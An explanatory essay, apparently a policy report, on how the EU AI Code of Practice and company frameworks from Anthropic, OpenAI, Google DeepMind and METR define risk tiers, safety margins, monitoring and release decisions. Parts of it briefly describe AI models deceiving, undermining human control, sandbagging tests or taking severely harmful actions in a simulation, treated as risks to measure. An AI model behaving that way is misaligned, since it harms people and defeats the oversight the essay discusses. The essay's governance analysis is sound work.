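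Anthropic treated Claude Fable 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company could therefore release the model above the CB-1 threshold and below the CB-2 threshold. CB-2 would meet the requirement for a tier that the model hasn't reached, but only while that judgement holds.

### Moving the threshold

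Setting limits in advance is supposed to stop a company from finding reasons to release a model it has already built. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls tiers a form of pre-commitment, and CSET thinks they prevent providers from flexibly adjusting their risk tolerance before a deployment decision.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories update their Frameworks as appropriate, record how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. A company could therefore confirm a looser risk tier on Monday and release the model on Tuesday, and the AI Office might not see the change until the following Monday. The company would still have to justify the new tier, and the timing recorded in the changelog would be embarrassing.

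Companies can change their thresholds, as Anthropic (2026) did in May when it revised the one for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) considers the new wording a reasonable description of the main danger but worries that it covers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and not other routes to a new weapon. Mowshowitz also expects that a leading company would change a threshold that its model had technically crossed in a way that seemed harmless.

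Such a change could be right, because a company that learns that a test overstates the danger should correct it. If companies could never make such corrections, they would probably set vaguer thresholds to begin with. But people outside the company need to see the reasons for the change, as well as the new wording, to judge whether it fixes an error or weakens the company's commitments. Under the Code, the AI Office receives those reasons, but the public may not.

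### A measurable tier and its safety margin

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, gives an example of a more measurable tier. Its cyber tier covers models that can carry out damaging attacks on their own at no more than the cost of human experts. In practice, a model reaches the tier if it succeeds half the time at attack challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

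The signatory must then add a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, and for safeguards that stop working. The Code doesn't specify its size.

For example, a company's tests might show that its model can complete five-hour challenges. Its earlier models turned out to handle challenges 20% longer than their tests had shown, which suggests that the new model's real limit is six hours. If better tools add another 25% after release, that limit will rise to seven and a half hours. A company that required the tier's safeguards only at eight hours would release the model without them, with a margin of just half an hour, while one that required them at four hours would already have them in place.

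METR's other tiers show that this is much harder outside cyber offence. For CBRN, the draft sets the tier at expert guidance that significantly raises a non-expert's chance of success with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people. It presumes that a model has reached this tier if it performs about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had taken precautions because they couldn't rule the danger out. This test is practical, but it measures how closely a model resembles those that caused concern in 2025.

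The same tier leaves out radiological weapons, because METR expects few deaths from them, and nuclear weapons, because the materials are hard to get. These are sensible reasons to estimate a low risk, but both kinds of weapon still need a tier because the Code's definition covers all four kinds. METR cautions that its draft may not fully follow the Code.

For manipulation, the draft has only a placeholder stating that someone should define a measurable tier.

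### How companies cover the four risks

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one for the company's own priorities and another that covers the Code's four risks more closely. Anthropic's second is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic (2026) says serves California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. OpenAI's two are the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers both subjects in one document. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3 in September 2025 and updated the announcement in April 2026, when version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

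| Company and document | CBRN | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological only | No threshold | No threshold | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, as described in July 2026 | All four kinds | Covered | Covered | Covered, with sabotage |
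| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | Covered | Handled elsewhere | AI self-improvement; other aspects under research |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Risk tiers | Risk tiers | Risk tiers | Risk tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3, updated April 2026 | Covered | Covered | Exploratory threshold | Automated research; exploratory approach to misalignment |
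| Mistral AI | No framework on METR's March 2025 list | Same | Same | Same |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers with published frameworks. None is from the EU, so the list doesn't include Mistral AI, the obvious European company to compare. The list predates the final Code, which Mistral has since signed. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, it must give the AI Office a full Framework, but, as with Model Reports, it doesn't always have to publish a summary. Mistral could therefore have risk tiers without a public document describing them, but outsiders couldn't compare those tiers with other developers'.

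The Code seems to have made the most difference to how persuasion is treated. OpenAI's first framework included persuasion as a risk category. Its top level, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz found the reasoning unconvincing. The Frontier Governance Framework again has risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

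Anthropic's December 2025 summary of its Frontier Compliance Framework didn't mention manipulation, but the company's July 2026 description did. California's law doesn't require companies to address manipulation, so the Code is the most likely reason for the change. The change doesn't show whether either company would hold back a model for being too persuasive.

The companies' approaches to loss of control differ more. Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. Access isn't a capability, so a model could cross this threshold without further training if its developer gave it new permissions. The threshold fits the Code's definition of loss of control fairly well, because what a model can access affects whether people can still control it.

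Google DeepMind looks instead for a basic level of instrumental reasoning at which a model could undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. Instrumental reasoning is the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement, but lists long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance in tests as subjects for further research.

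Automated research is easier to quantify. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happened in one. For example, if capability normally grew in a year by as much as a ninefold increase in computation would achieve, the company would look for a year of growth equivalent to about an 81-fold increase. But a developer could reach that pace and still have full control of its models, so the threshold measures only one possible cause of losing control.

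Even where two companies cover the same risk, their thresholds may not be comparable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI's indicators were mostly qualitative and that the company did not clearly map them to particular tests or numerical thresholds. One company's model could exceed its threshold while another's did not, and outsiders would not know whether the models or the thresholds differed.

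### The case for capability tiers

A large advantage of defining risk tiers by capability rather than harm is that a company can test for capability before release. The harm from a biological attack can be measured only after the attack, when it is too late to decide whether to release the model. A capability tier also doesn't require the company to estimate how many people want to carry out such an attack, which intelligence agencies would struggle to do.

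A model also keeps its capabilities when its safeguards fail. If someone steals its parameters or gets past its filters, the risk depends on what the model can do without those protections. A risk estimate that assumed every safeguard worked would make the most dangerous models look safe until a safeguard failed.

Capability tiers work best for cyber offence, where the test resembles the attack. They also work reasonably well for weapons, if the company takes into account that written tests are poor predictors of success in a laboratory.

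### Exposure and actual harm

What a capability tier leaves out is exposure, meaning how many people can use the model and what it can reach. In an invented comparison, a very capable model has 1,000 vetted users, and a weaker one, just below the tier, has 100 million users and poor filters. One user in a million attempts an attack. The stronger model gives each attacker a 10% chance of success and the weaker one gives 1%:

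1,000 × 0.000001 × 0.10 = 0.0001 successful attacks

100,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 1 successful attack

Only the stronger model reaches the tier, even though the weaker one does 10,000 times as much damage. Vetting would probably widen the gap, since it should keep out many would-be attackers. Hugging Face saw this danger in assessing a model without its context.

The problem is worse for manipulation. A model that changed the votes of 1% of its users would be far below OpenAI's old top level, at which a model could convince almost anyone, but with enough users it could decide a close election. A tier based on the effect of one conversation has to be either so low that ordinary chatbots reach it or too high to catch the danger.

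Tiers based only on capability can misjudge the risk of loss of control. Claude Mythos 5.1 was at least as good at cyberattacks as Mythos 5, but it took severely harmful actions much less often in Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident. Such tiers would rate the two models as equally dangerous or the newer one as more dangerous.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to discuss a common standard for risk tiers, favours quantitative tiers that make clear how a hazardous capability relates to expected harm. Where quantitative modelling doesn't work, it wants systematic qualitative modelling. It cites nuclear safety and aviation as industries where quantitative risk modelling is best practice. The comparison is somewhat generous, because airlines have decades of accident records and AI companies have data on very few catastrophes. Still, it is better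 to include the number of users in an estimate, even if that makes it less precise.

The Code allows this approach but doesn't require it. A tier for loss of control could combine the ability to sabotage a company's work with how often the model tries, and a tier for manipulation could combine persuasive effect with the expected audience. Both would satisfy Measure 4.1, since capability would still be part of the definition. According to AI Frontiers, companies have typically just compared test results with capability thresholds, without estimating risk. The Code requires them to produce the estimate, but a company that prefers simple tiers can define them without using it.

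### Monitoring after release

Post-market monitoring, under Measure 3.5, is the Code's main source of information about exposure and harm as they happen. Signatories gather information about a model's effects as well as its capabilities, for example from user feedback, incident reports, breaches of the rules on use, and discussions on public forums. They must also monitor the model in any products they run that are built on it. OpenAI can therefore monitor its model well in ChatGPT, but has little information about how a bank uses the same model.

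Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The access requirement doesn't apply if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means, among other things, that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks.

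That exemption again relies heavily on capability, and the reference model may never have gone through the Code's assessment. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can be the reference, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. The signatory must also check for new scenarios and for known differences that could materially increase the risk. A much larger audience should count as such a difference, though the Code doesn't state this.

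How often a company reassesses its models also matters. Under the November revision of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a company would run light tests before giving a model new tools and each time the model's effective training compute doubles. With some exceptions, it would also fully reassess its most capable models on the market at least every six months. A model whose audience grew tenfold in that time would then be reassessed even if its capabilities hadn't changed.

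Measure 4.2 mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, but nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. A model released for download therefore has to have a wider safety margin from the start, and METR's draft would not allow open release of a model that had reached its CBRN tier.

### Proceeding or holding back

Measure 4.2 requires a signatory to act before going further if it finds a risk unacceptable or can foresee that the risk soon will be. The signatory can hold the model back, restrict who uses it or add safeguards, and must then identify, analyse and judge the risks again. The rule applies to development and use as well as sale, so a company must take these steps before it continues developing a model it considers too dangerous to release.

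In the chlorine example, a filter might reduce the share of gangs that reach the control system from 5% to 2%, which would lower expected deaths from 1 a year to 0.4. The model would stay in the same tier because its underlying ability hadn't changed, but the signatory might now accept the risk. Its Model Report would have to compare the risk with safeguards in place against what the model could do when fully tested. It would also have to describe foreseeable conditions in which the justification for accepting the risk would fail, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the filter.

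It is less clear whether a company may argue that its model adds little risk because competitors' models are just as dangerous. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Under the current policy, it does not unconditionally promise to meet the recommendations it makes for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When a decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with other companies' models, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

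The Code allows this kind of argument for security. A model needs no protection against theft under Commitment 6 if it is less capable than one that anybody can download, since a thief would gain nothing. Measure 4.2 has no equivalent exemption. Its test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and that phrase could mean either all the harm people do with the model or only the harm they couldn't have done with another.

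The choice of reading could determine whether a model is released. If 5% of the gangs already got into the control system using a competitor's public model, a new model with the same ability would add no expected deaths on the narrower reading. The competitor could then make the same argument about its next model, and both models would stay on the market although neither company had shown that one death a year was acceptable. The broader reading avoids this and fits the Code's purpose better, but it could keep a careful company's model off the market while the gangs went on using the competitor's.
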